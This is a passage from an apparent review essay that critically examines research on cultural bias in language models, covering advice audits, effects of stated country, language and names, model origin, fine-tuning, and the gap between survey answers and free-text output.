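The Japan reversal disappears. Advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68, about the same as advice to Mexican and Chinese users and well above the midpoint. The models did give less individualist advice when the user claimed to be Japanese, but without a valid anchor there is no way to tell whether they adjusted too much.

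Differences between the models survive because all three had the same anchors. Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged between 3.9 and 4.0, and Gemini about 3.5.

The workplace exception still holds, but more weakly. Replies about the manager had the lowest average of the ten dilemmas, but that average was about 3.1, which is balanced rather than deferential, and replies about the religious event were almost as low, at about 3.2. The asker in the manager dilemma also says that objecting could seriously damage their career, so advice to be careful may be meant to protect the asker, not the hierarchy. By contrast, the large gap for the unhappy marriage came mostly from its low anchor, since those replies averaged about 3.9, close to the overall average.

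### Country labels and language

The judges' instructions named the user's country, so the judges might have rated the same advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. The study can check this, though it wasn't designed to, because it used English for Nigeria and so the Nigerian prompts that didn't name a country were identical to the American ones. Replies to these prompts averaged 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American. For this pair at least, naming the country made little difference to the ratings, though it might matter more for India or Japan.

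It also follows that a third of the "Nigerian" replies went to a user who had given no hint of being Nigerian, yet those replies are counted as evidence that models give Nigerians Western advice.

Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.8. English prompts naming India averaged 3.05, almost 1.2 points below the American baseline, while those naming China, Mexico or Japan averaged 3.50. Naming Germany raised the average to 4.40. The models' advice therefore changed with the country named, and they seem to associate some countries with family duty far more than others.

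Jeripity Venkata reports this effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. It was −1.21 for Gemini, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −0.55 for Claude. Jeripity Venkata calls all three effects large, but each depends on a baseline of only ten American replies. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from −1.35 to 0.13, which includes zero.

Language mattered much less. The cleanest comparison is between the two conditions that named the country, one in English and one in the country's main language. In the main language, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist and GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more. The study describes these as three different mechanisms, with GPT-5.4 responding only to the stated country. But GPT-5.4's estimate is close to Gemini's, and the p-values (0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for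 Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4) are weak evidence after three tests. Google Translate produced the non-English prompts, so awkward or unusually formal wording could also explain some of these small shifts.

### Individualist, or on the asker's side?

Even a valid rating above 3 wouldn't necessarily mean that a model favours individualism. Several askers say what they want, although Jeripity Venkata describes the dilemmas as symmetric. The student says "I want to leave this program", the newly married woman says "I do not want to give up my career", and the person with anxiety says "I genuinely need help". A model that always sided with the asker would score as individualist on all three.

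Backing the asker could itself be called individualist, because the parents and husband aren't there to put their side. In these ten dilemmas, siding with the asker and putting personal achievement first would lead to the same advice. The advice would differ for a woman who wants to leave her job to nurse her father while her friends call it a waste of her education. A model that sides with the asker would support her decision, while one that puts personal achievement first would question it. None of the ten dilemmas has an asker who wants the family's option and faces pressure to reject it. Pairing each dilemma with a reversed version would separate the two explanations.

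Some dilemmas also involve considerations that have little to do with individualism. The person with anxiety has had severe symptoms for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended therapy, so advice to see the therapist could come from concern for health. Advice to report a relative could come from concern for the victims, and someone who reports may be putting the safety of strangers before both personal comfort and family loyalty.

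The judges couldn't take any of this into account, because their instructions included the reply and the country but not the dilemma. Their ratings correlated at 0.575, so each judge's ratings explain only about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging over hundreds of replies removes much of the random disagreement but not a bias both judges share, and no human rated any of the replies as a check. If both judges rate "listen to your parents, then decide for yourself" as 4 when most people would call it balanced, every average in the study is too high.

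The judges also scored autonomy, authority and family separately, and Jeripity Venkata uses DeepSeek-V3's scores to argue that models push people towards autonomy and away from family duty. The autonomy scores were very high, at 4.62 for Claude, 4.64 for GPT-5.4 and 4.37 for Gemini. The family score of 2.77 is harder to interpret. The judges' instructions define 1 as strongly collectivist and 5 as strongly individualist, and give no separate definition for family. On that definition, 2.77 means the advice leaned slightly towards family, the opposite of what the study concludes about family.

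Scores for human advice would help to interpret all these scores. Judges could rate replies from newspaper advice columns in Lagos, Delhi and Seoul alongside models' replies to similar problems, without knowing which came from a model. If Nigerian columnists also told the woman to keep her job, a high rating for a model's advice would be weak evidence of a Western default.

### Does advice change when the user names a country?

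Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found much less adaptation than Jeripity Venkata did. Pourdavood rewrote 55 World Values Survey questions as requests for advice and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, first without a country and then adding "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries, including Sweden, the United States, India, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt.

At least some of these requests are better balanced than Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas. In one request, a father says his son has just come out as gay, his parents want him to tell the son it is wrong, and his wife wants to support the son. He says he is torn, so Claude can't settle the question by agreeing with him.

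Claude Sonnet 4 also served as the judge. Given the original survey question and the reply, it chose the point on the survey's scale that best matched the position the advice implied. A human coder independently rated 40 of the 715 replies. Their ratings differed from the model's by an average of 0.175 scale points and never by more than one. This check relied on one person and a small sample, but Jeripity Venkata's ratings have no such check.

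Naming a country barely changed the advice. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, and none of the 12 countries had a statistically significant effect. That average could hide some movement, because a conservative shift raises scores on some of the survey's scales and lowers them on others. Counting the comparisons that changed is more informative. Of the 545 with usable survey data, three-quarters showed no change in position. Of the 138 that did change, 60% moved towards the named country's survey average.

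The two results may be compatible, because the studies measure different things. Suppose Claude tells a father in Sweden to support his gay son, and tells one in Egypt to support him but to explain the decision to the grandparents first. The Egyptian reply gives more weight to family, which Jeripity Venkata's judges would probably notice. Its position on homosexuality is the same, so Pourdavood's score wouldn't change. The topics also differ, since Pourdavood included subjects such as military coups and unwelcome neighbours, where a model has less reason to mention family. Jeripity Venkata's estimate for Claude was also uncertain, and it concerns a later version. Scoring both sets of replies with both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

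Pourdavood also classified how firmly Claude gave its advice.

| Subject | Left to the user's culture or values | Equal weight | Several views, with a lean | Clear recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and family | 0.0% | 3.3% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| Tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Political authority | 1.5% | 12.3% | 65.4% | 20.8% |
| Religion | 3.8% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 17.7% |
| Abortion, euthanasia and similar moral issues | 8.5% | 2.3% | 76.2% | 13.1% |
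| Economic values | 5.4% | 3.1% | 82.3% | 9.2% |

The mix was similar for every country, and Claude was no more likely to leave a question to the user's own culture when the user wrote from Egypt or Nigeria than from Sweden. It was firmest about gender and family, where the models Jeripity Venkata tested also gave strongly individualist advice. Their replies about the woman's career averaged about 4.3, one of that study's clearest results once the faulty anchor is removed.

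### Moral rules drawn from film plots

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) looks at moral judgement outside advice, comparing the rules of conduct that people and GPT-4o draw from the same stories. The stories are film plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each from the United States, China, India and Iran. For each film, three people from its country each wrote three to five rules that the plot brought to mind and that their culture would accept, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married."

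GPT-4o wrote five rules for each plot without being given a country, and another five "as someone with" the relevant cultural background. The first set isn't a pure default, because a plot about a character called Rajesh already suggests India. Other people from each country then rated all the rules from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how specific they were to the culture.

| | United States | China | India | Iran |
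|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: GPT-4o, no country named | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy: human-written | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Specificity: GPT-4o, no country named | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Specificity: human-written | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as rules written by people, except in China, where they were slightly less accurate. Its American rules scored highest, but so did the rules that Americans wrote, so this isn't evidence that the model understands American norms better. Perhaps American raters are more generous.

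The model's rules were slightly less specific in every country, by 0.2 or 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's accuracy comes partly from rules that people anywhere would accept. The human rules were fairly generic too, with no country's average reaching 3. Naming the culture made almost no difference to either rating.

This looks more like the generic children's stories and office emails than like an American default. The evidence for an American default comes from a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the accuracy of 20 rules from each country. It rated each rule 30 times without a cultural background and 30 times from the perspective of each of the four countries. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the default ratings and each country's was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. This measure ignores how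 far apart two ratings are, so even 0.33 doesn't necessarily mean a serious moral disagreement.

These figures compare the model with its own simulated Americans, Iranians, Indians and Chinese, not with real people. If its simulated Chinese are a caricature, the divergence will be large even when real Chinese people largely agree with the default. One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests that this can happen. For the rule "It is bad to work all of the time", the default ratings showed strong agreement, while the simulated Chinese mostly disagreed. Real Chinese raters agreed moderately, closer to the default than to the simulation. The researchers added this rule by hand to a set chosen for stereotypes, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

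The simulation of Iranians had a similar problem. GPT-4o predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors shouldn't live alone, but the Iranian raters were divided. Only five people rated each rule, and many of the participants lived in English-speaking countries, so the ratings may not represent opinion in Iran or China either.

The experiment does show that when GPT-4o judges conduct without being given an identity, its judgements are closest to those it attributes to Americans. That resembles what Li and colleagues found when models completed sentences about a neighbour of unstated nationality. To find out whose norms the default follows, researchers would need to compare it with people's ratings. Liu and colleagues had people from each country rate the accuracy of their own country's rules, but didn't use those ratings for this comparison.

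### Values in real conversations

Researchers wrote all the dilemmas and rating tasks above. *Values in the Wild*, whose method of extracting value phrases is described earlier, used real users' requests instead. Anthropic researchers took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the replies and did most of the labelling, and no human read users' conversations.

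The labelling produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Jeripity Venkata cites this research as showing that Claude emphasises personal autonomy and individual enablement in about 35% of exchanges, but autonomy isn't among the ten most common values. Most of those ten describe good service and careful work, which would suit an assistant in any country.

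Values that bear on the woman's dilemma are further down the list. "Filial piety" is in a long tail of rare values. Three-quarters of all the values each occurred in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125. Few users may have asked about their parents, so the rarity of "filial piety" doesn't show that Claude neglects them. "Healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common when people asked for relationship advice. That label could cover telling someone to ignore their mother or to stop reading their partner's messages, so it isn't clear evidence of a Western norm, though the phrase may sound like Western therapy.

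The study offers some support for the idea that models side with the asker. Claude usually supported the values that users expressed and often repeated them, for example by answering "authenticity" with "authenticity". It strongly resisted them in only 3% of conversations, mostly when users wanted something likely to break Anthropic's rules. But it was more likely to reframe users' values in conversations about relationships and personal wellbeing, which are the closest to Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas.

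A follow-up from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, covers 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages. The researchers grouped the original 3,307 values into 339 and looked for those that tend to occur together. This gave four axes:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution

None of the four is individualism–collectivism. Together they capture about 15% of the variation, which The Decoder notes is the variation left after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and the researchers couldn't fully rule out that it labels some languages differently from others.

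Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic, on an axis that measures deference to the user, not to elders or authority. If a woman writing in Arabic wants to keep her job against her family's wishes, a more deferential reply would be more likely to take her side, and so would be more individualist in Jeripity Venkata's terms.

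The same data could answer the more relevant question of how often Claude expresses autonomy and family duty in each language when a user's wishes conflict with their family's. Anthropic has labels for 339 values in each conversation, along with its topic and the values the user expressed. Its researchers could use these to find such conversations and compare languages separately for users who want to follow their family and users who don't.

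## What changes the default: language, names or the model's origin?

A user who never names a country can still give the model clues about one. Asking for a wedding story in Turkish, or signing the request "Priya", might change the wedding the model describes. The model's origin might also matter, because its developers chose the training text and decided which answers to reward. To separate these influences, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed. This is fairly easy for a name or a sentence about where the user lives. It is harder for language, because translation also changes tone, and hardest for origin, because models from companies in different countries also differ in many other ways.

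### Chinese and English prompts

The best-known study of the effect of language is *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. They collected 100 answers per language for each test and reset the model each time, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

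Some tests concerned social orientation, meaning whether someone puts the self or the group first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", and chose how much two circles should overlap to represent a person's closeness to relatives or colleagues. Other tests concerned thinking style. The models rated how far personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour, and estimated the chance that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults. They also judged whether the premises that everything made of plants is healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants imply that cigarettes are healthy.

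In Chinese, both models chose circles that overlapped more, put more weight on circumstances and expected more change. They were also more likely to reject the cigarette argument, which is logically valid but absurd. Psychologists associate all of these answers with East Asian samples.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings and choices. Lu, Song and Zhang also analysed some wording and found that Chinese replies more often gave a range of scores or made the answer depend on the situation, but these were replies to test questions, not stories or emails. The test closest to ordinary use asked GPT for advice on an insurance advertisement, though it too had the model pick from a list. GPT leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

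Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards", which by convention means differences of about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. That convention comes from research on people, whose answers vary a lot. A hundred answers from one model to one question may hardly vary, so a shift of a fraction of a point can count as large. The slogans are better evidence that a user might notice the difference.

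Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5, with 30 to 60 items per main experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the original study. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four main experiments, only scattered effects in individual models.

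However, Sun and Wang's experiments aren't close copies of the originals. Lu, Song and Zhang hadn't released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction could easily hide an effect of language. When Sun and Wang reused the original circles in an extra experiment, ERNIE's choices again differed by language. The original result may well hold for the two models that produced it, but it doesn't seem safe to assume that it holds for others.

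Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) included some free-text tasks in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in English and Chinese, running each task 100 times for each combination of model and language. One task was to describe a crowded scene. In human studies, Japanese participants mention more of the background than Americans do. The models showed the reverse pattern, with more attention to context in English than in Chinese. However, the study measured this by counting objects, so longer English descriptions could be enough to explain the result.

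Language has a clearer effect on places than on outlook. It strongly influenced which countries models chose for the CROQ questions but barely changed the ratings in Jeripity Venkata's advice audit once the user had named a country.

### Better Danish, but not more Danish values

If language were a strong cue, a model that improved at Danish might also come closer to Danish opinion. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English. Its prompts asked the model to imagine surveying a number of random people on a topic, ten for example, and write out their replies. The prompts named no country, so only the language hinted at who these people were.

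GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The value polarity score is the share in favour:

value polarity = replies in favour / (replies in favour + replies against)

If seven imagined people accept divorce and three object, the model's score on divorce is 0.7. Rystrøm and colleagues calculated the same share for real respondents to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. A model's cultural alignment is the rank correlation between its scores and a population's across all topics. Because only the order of topics matters, a model that overstated Danish support by 20 points on every topic could still have perfect alignment.

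They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A regression then related alignment to ability in each language:

alignment = model's baseline + 0.62 × consistency + slope × language ability + error

Language ability is the model's average score on benchmarks in that language. Consistency is the correlation between the model's polarity scores when it answers twice on the same topics. The equation includes consistency because erratic answers can't correlate strongly with anything. It also has a separate slope for each model family in each language, which shows whether alignment rises with ability.

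For Gemma, the slope was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was positive in English (0.11, p = 0.04), unclear in Portuguese (0.089, p = 0.10), near zero in Danish (0.009, p = 0.89) and negative in Dutch (−0.19, p = 0.004). With three models per family, one unusual release could change a slope considerably. Rystrøm and colleagues add a third family, OLMo, in the published version and report inconsistent results for it too.

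They also checked, in each language, whether each model matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak that language natively. All six models did in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Even the better matches were loose, with the best alignment only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95.

The replies are free text, but they express the opinions of imaginary people. So they show which population a model assumes when prompted in Danish, but may not show what it would tell a Danish woman whose family wants her to give up her job.

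### Local knowledge that models leave unused

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) open *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* with this example and call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

They varied two things, the prompt's language and whether it began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The languages were English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most questions offered an American answer and a local one, such as George and Sergey as likely names. The gap is

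gap = local answers (English, country stated) − local answers (local language, no country stated)

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for the 8B version. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no country.

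The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the answer that fitted the country, averaged over the five countries. Random guessing would get about half of the two-option questions right.

| Questions | Language only | Country stated | Steering, no country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 100.0% | 79.7% |
| Names | 60.7% | 90.9% | 73.7% |
| Cultural questions drafted by o1-preview | 55.7% | 78.6% | 60.6% |
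| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75.2% | 86.0% | 76.9% |

A model that names the right city every time must already have the information, so local knowledge is present but often goes unused until the prompt states the country. Even one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, greatly narrowed the gap for every model and language.

When the prompt was in English and named no country, Gemma 2 9B gave the American answer about 60% of the time. Adding "I live in the United States" raised this to about 90%, so the default in these tests wasn't simply American. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the model treats English as a language for everyone.

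The gap also combines two changes, because one prompt is in English and names a country, while the other is in the local language and names none. A model with poor Bengali could have a large gap even if leaving out the country mattered little. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two for about 80 models and 13 locales by also asking questions unrelated to culture. In an invented example, a model scores 20 points lower in Bengali than in English on general questions, but only 12 points lower on questions about Bangladesh. The local language has given it an eight-point advantage on local knowledge, which its weaker Bengali hides. The researchers found such an advantage in nearly all settings, so the local language does help models retrieve local facts, though not always by enough to show in the raw scores.

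The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the numbers a middle layer of the model produced for prompts with a country and for the same prompts without one. The difference between the two averages gave them a steering vector, which they added back while the model answered a prompt without a country. A vector made only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%, so the model seems to have a general way of adapting to a place. A similar vector also helped when the options came from several countries, which suggests that the vector doesn't only mean "not American", as it might when there are just two options.

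Stating the country in a prompt makes the resulting stories more alike. The researchers generated 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a stated country, and measured how similar the stories were. Average similarity rose for all five models reported, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Some increase is to be expected, since naming a country such as Turkey narrows the subject. An LLM judge also rated the stories with a stated country as more stereotypical. Steered stories were more varied and less stereotypical than those with a stated country, so a story can be local without relying as much on stereotypes.

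### What a name suggests

Many users unintentionally give a chatbot a cultural cue through their name, which it may ask for, store in its memory or read on a CV. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora et al., 2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures by adding them to requests for suggestions.

To isolate the effect of a name, they made the same requests without one and subtracted the result. This matters because some cultures came up more than others even when the prompt gave no name, with Japan and India the most frequent. Suppose a model suggests Japanese dishes to 15% of anonymous users and to 60% of users called Haruto. The name then accounts for 45 percentage points, not the full 60. Japan's prominence also matches the CROQ results, although this experiment never told the model to choose a place.

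Even after the subtraction, models still assumed a cultural identity from names for many of the cultures tested. Pawar and colleagues warn that this can assign people to the wrong culture or flatten a mixed identity into one. A user named Fatima might live in Lagos, Istanbul or Manchester, and might want a recipe for lasagne. A model may stereotype her if it relies on her name, or give her an American default if it ignores the name.

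A result for names may not hold for other cues. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying a user's background, including names and explicit statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues mostly had similar effects, but the differences were big enough to change conclusions about which groups a model treats differently. A study that finds no bias when it uses names could find some if users stated their nationality.

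### Chinese and American models

People often explain a Western default by noting that most of the best-known models come from American companies. Chinese models are an imperfect test of this explanation because their developers also train on a lot of English text.

The largest comparisons use surveys. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral concerns. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese or giving them a Chinese persona brought their answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people.

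Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested five models from each country on Hofstede's 24 questions. Their prompts gave the model the role of an average person from one of 20 countries, so they tested cultural prompting and not the default. They scored the results by

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's error for that country

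The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13 and China 0.87. The Chinese models matched American values better than the American models did, in both English and Chinese. But the choice of measure affects the results. India had the smallest error, which the researchers attributed to its being near the global average, where the simulated countries all tended to cluster.

A model's survey answers can also look American by accident. On a ten-point question about religion, the average was 6.7 for Americans, 6.4 for Slovaks and 2.8 for Chinese respondents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model answered 7 for nearly all of 63 personas, whatever their country. That model would seem close to the United States and far from China even if it tended to answer 7 whatever the question.

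In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among options from 12 cultures without any information about the user. They chose British options 18% of the time and American options 17%, each about twice an equal share. A model's country of origin didn't predict how skewed its choices were. China's DeepSeek V3.2 and America's Llama 3.3 70B were the most skewed, and China's Qwen3 8B and America's Gemma 3n E4B were the least. Model size may have affected the results. The researchers averaged over different orders of the options, which would make a small model that often chose by position look balanced.

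*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's origin affects the values it expresses. Qwen's responses to statements on social and cultural issues fitted Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, although DeepSeek's did not. But the Chinese models received prompts in Chinese and the American models received them in English, so this comparison can't separate the effect of origin from that of language.

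Little of the evidence on origin comes from free text. Hu and colleagues varied origin and language independently and found that neither reliably produced the expected pattern, but they had only one company's models from each country. In the DOVE comparison of essays, a model's origin didn't predict which country's texts it came closest to. *LLM-GLOBE* also collected open-ended answers from Chinese and American models. No study has yet compared enough Chinese and American models on advice and stories to show whether origin matters there.

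### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with its finished version removes most of the differences between companies, because both versions learned from the same initial text. *Location Not Found* made this comparison using its place-dependent questions for several model families, including Gemma 3, Qwen, OLMo 3 and Falcon 3. The finished models had the stronger American bias already described, but spread their answers more evenly among countries that share a language. The researchers call this a "Cultural Alignment Tax" and suggest that current training sacrifices local detail.

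A change in style could produce both results. For example, a base model might answer a question in Spanish with Mexico's rule alone, while the finished model lists the rules in Mexico, Spain, Bolivia and the United States. The longer answer would raise the first measure because it includes an American fact, and improve the second because it covers more Spanish-speaking countries. Comparing answers of similar length, or only the first country each answer mentions, would help rule this out.

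Other comparisons don't show a uniform move towards the United States either. In CROQ, the later stages of training favoured Japan more consistently than the United States. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences, much like a bride's wishes against her family's. Fine-tuning moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly towards allowing personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm. This split suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always teach American individualism.

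Hu and colleagues found a persistently cheerful tone in tasks about emotion, which they attribute to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess because they didn't test any base models.

An experiment can better isolate the effect of training by starting from one base model and training copies of it in opposite directions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to train copies of a model towards each end of a cultural value, with three common methods, and saves versions along the way. Asking each saved version to write a wedding story as well would show whether a preference learned from these questions carries over into free text.

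## Do survey scores and free text agree for the same model?

A preference that a model learns from multiple-choice questions may or may not show up in its stories, and likewise any survey score may not predict what a model writes. Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o close to Finland based on ten short answers. For someone who wants a wedding toast from GPT-4o, that placement matters only if the toast leans the same way as the answers. Comparing one model's survey score with another model's stories can't show whether it does, because any difference could come from the models.

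The four studies below each tested the same models in more than one format. They depart only a little from a questionnaire, by dropping the answer options, asking for a decision with reasons, or asking for a choice between two actions. None of them tests unconstrained generation.

### Political statements with and without options

The comparison between survey scores and free text started with politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four options ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. The test converts the answers into a position on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Some of the statements are about topics that also appear in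 value surveys, including religion and sex.

Twelve earlier studies had given this test to language models, and ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models each statement with its four options but didn't insist on a choice. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a small model called Zephyr never chose an option, and the other version of GPT-3.5 did so only once. Mistral 7B, the model that chose most often, didn't choose for about a quarter of the statements.

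The researchers read 100 of these non-answers. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only six were outright refusals. So for most of these models the usual reply to a political statement was a short essay that took no position, which the test cannot score.

The researchers then pressed the models for an answer in stages, from "only answer with the label" up to a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied most of the time, and GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned a lost job. A model's published position on this test can therefore depend on how strongly the prompt pressed for an answer and whether the model responds to that pressure.

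Röttger and colleagues compared survey answers with free text for the two models that complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They used ten forced open-ended prompts, which asked for a text such as a blog post or an opinion piece on each statement and told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in at least 99% of a sample of 200.

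On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when given answer options but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

Both models were unstable even within one format. When they chose from a list of options, swapping a word such as "view" for "thoughts" in the question was enough to produce contradictory answers from GPT-3.5 on 23 statements and from Mistral on 14. But random instability should produce changes in both directions, and all 42 changes between formats went in the same direction. This suggests that the models agree too readily when they see a list of options, or disagree too readily when they write an opinion piece, or both. In the hand-checked sample of free texts, 79% disagreed with the statement and 16% agreed.

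Röttger and colleagues also report that the free texts were more right-wing and libertarian. The evidence that this reflects the models' real politics is weak.

The reported percentages mean that, on the economic axis, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes and 7 of Mistral's 10 were towards the right. On the social axis, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 changes and 9 of Mistral's 13 were towards the libertarian end. Every change was from agreement to disagreement, so its direction depends on how the test's writers worded the statement. A model that stops agreeing that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" is scored as more libertarian, whether the change is specific to sex or the model simply disagrees more often in essays.

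Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice question, although the wording could move them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier research that found models' political leanings consistent in direction across questionnaires. It treats its own results as positions on the test, not as evidence of unconstrained political reasoning. That limit is needed because a habit of agreeing with statements could affect several questionnaires in the same way but not show up in an essay.

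### Nine cultural dimensions in two formats

*LLM-GLOBE* made the same kind of comparison for culture, using the nine dimensions of the GLOBE project. It tested four American models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) and four Chinese ones (Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0, GLM-4 and Qwen-14B), all from 2024 or earlier.

The closed-ended half used 75 seven-point GLOBE survey items. Before each item, the prompt gave the model a job, such as executive at a particular type of company. The jobs covered 163 combinations of industry and company at three levels of seniority, which made 489 jobs and 489 × 75 = 36,675 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times.

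The open half had 900 prompts, 100 for each dimension. People wrote ten of each hundred, and GPT-4 wrote the other 90 from those examples. Each prompt describes a situation and asks for a decision with a short explanation, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or give the same amount to everyone in a role. This allows a freer answer than a seven-point scale, but the model still has to decide, often between two options in the prompt. The American models were tested in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese.

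The table shows seven of the nine dimensions, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The human scores date from 2004.

| Dimension | US models, closed | US models, open | Americans | Chinese models, closed | Chinese models, open | Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.77 | 6.83 | 5.06 | 4.23 | 6.23 | 3.68 |
| Power distance | 3.41 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 4.70 | 2.53 | 3.10 |
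| In-group collectivism | 3.28 | 4.51 | 5.77 | 4.65 | 5.10 | 5.09 |
| Performance orientation | 2.35 | 4.53 | 6.14 | 4.36 | 4.37 | 5.67 |
| Humane orientation | 2.97 | 6.29 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 5.27 | 5.32 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 3.36 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.48 | 5.28 |
| Assertiveness | 3.39 | 4.29 | 4.32 | 4.93 | 3.94 | 5.44 |

On gender egalitarianism, the conclusion depends on the format. The American models score as less egalitarian than both Americans and the Chinese models in the closed format, but more egalitarian than both in the open format.

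*LLM-GLOBE* concludes that the open scores are more valid than the closed ones, partly because the models' open scores are much more alike. For gender, the American models' open scores range only from 6.65 to 6.98, while their closed scores range from 3.05 to 4.29. Models trained on similar text probably should score alike, but they would also score alike if many of the prompts had only one respectable answer, and then the similarity would be weak evidence about culture.

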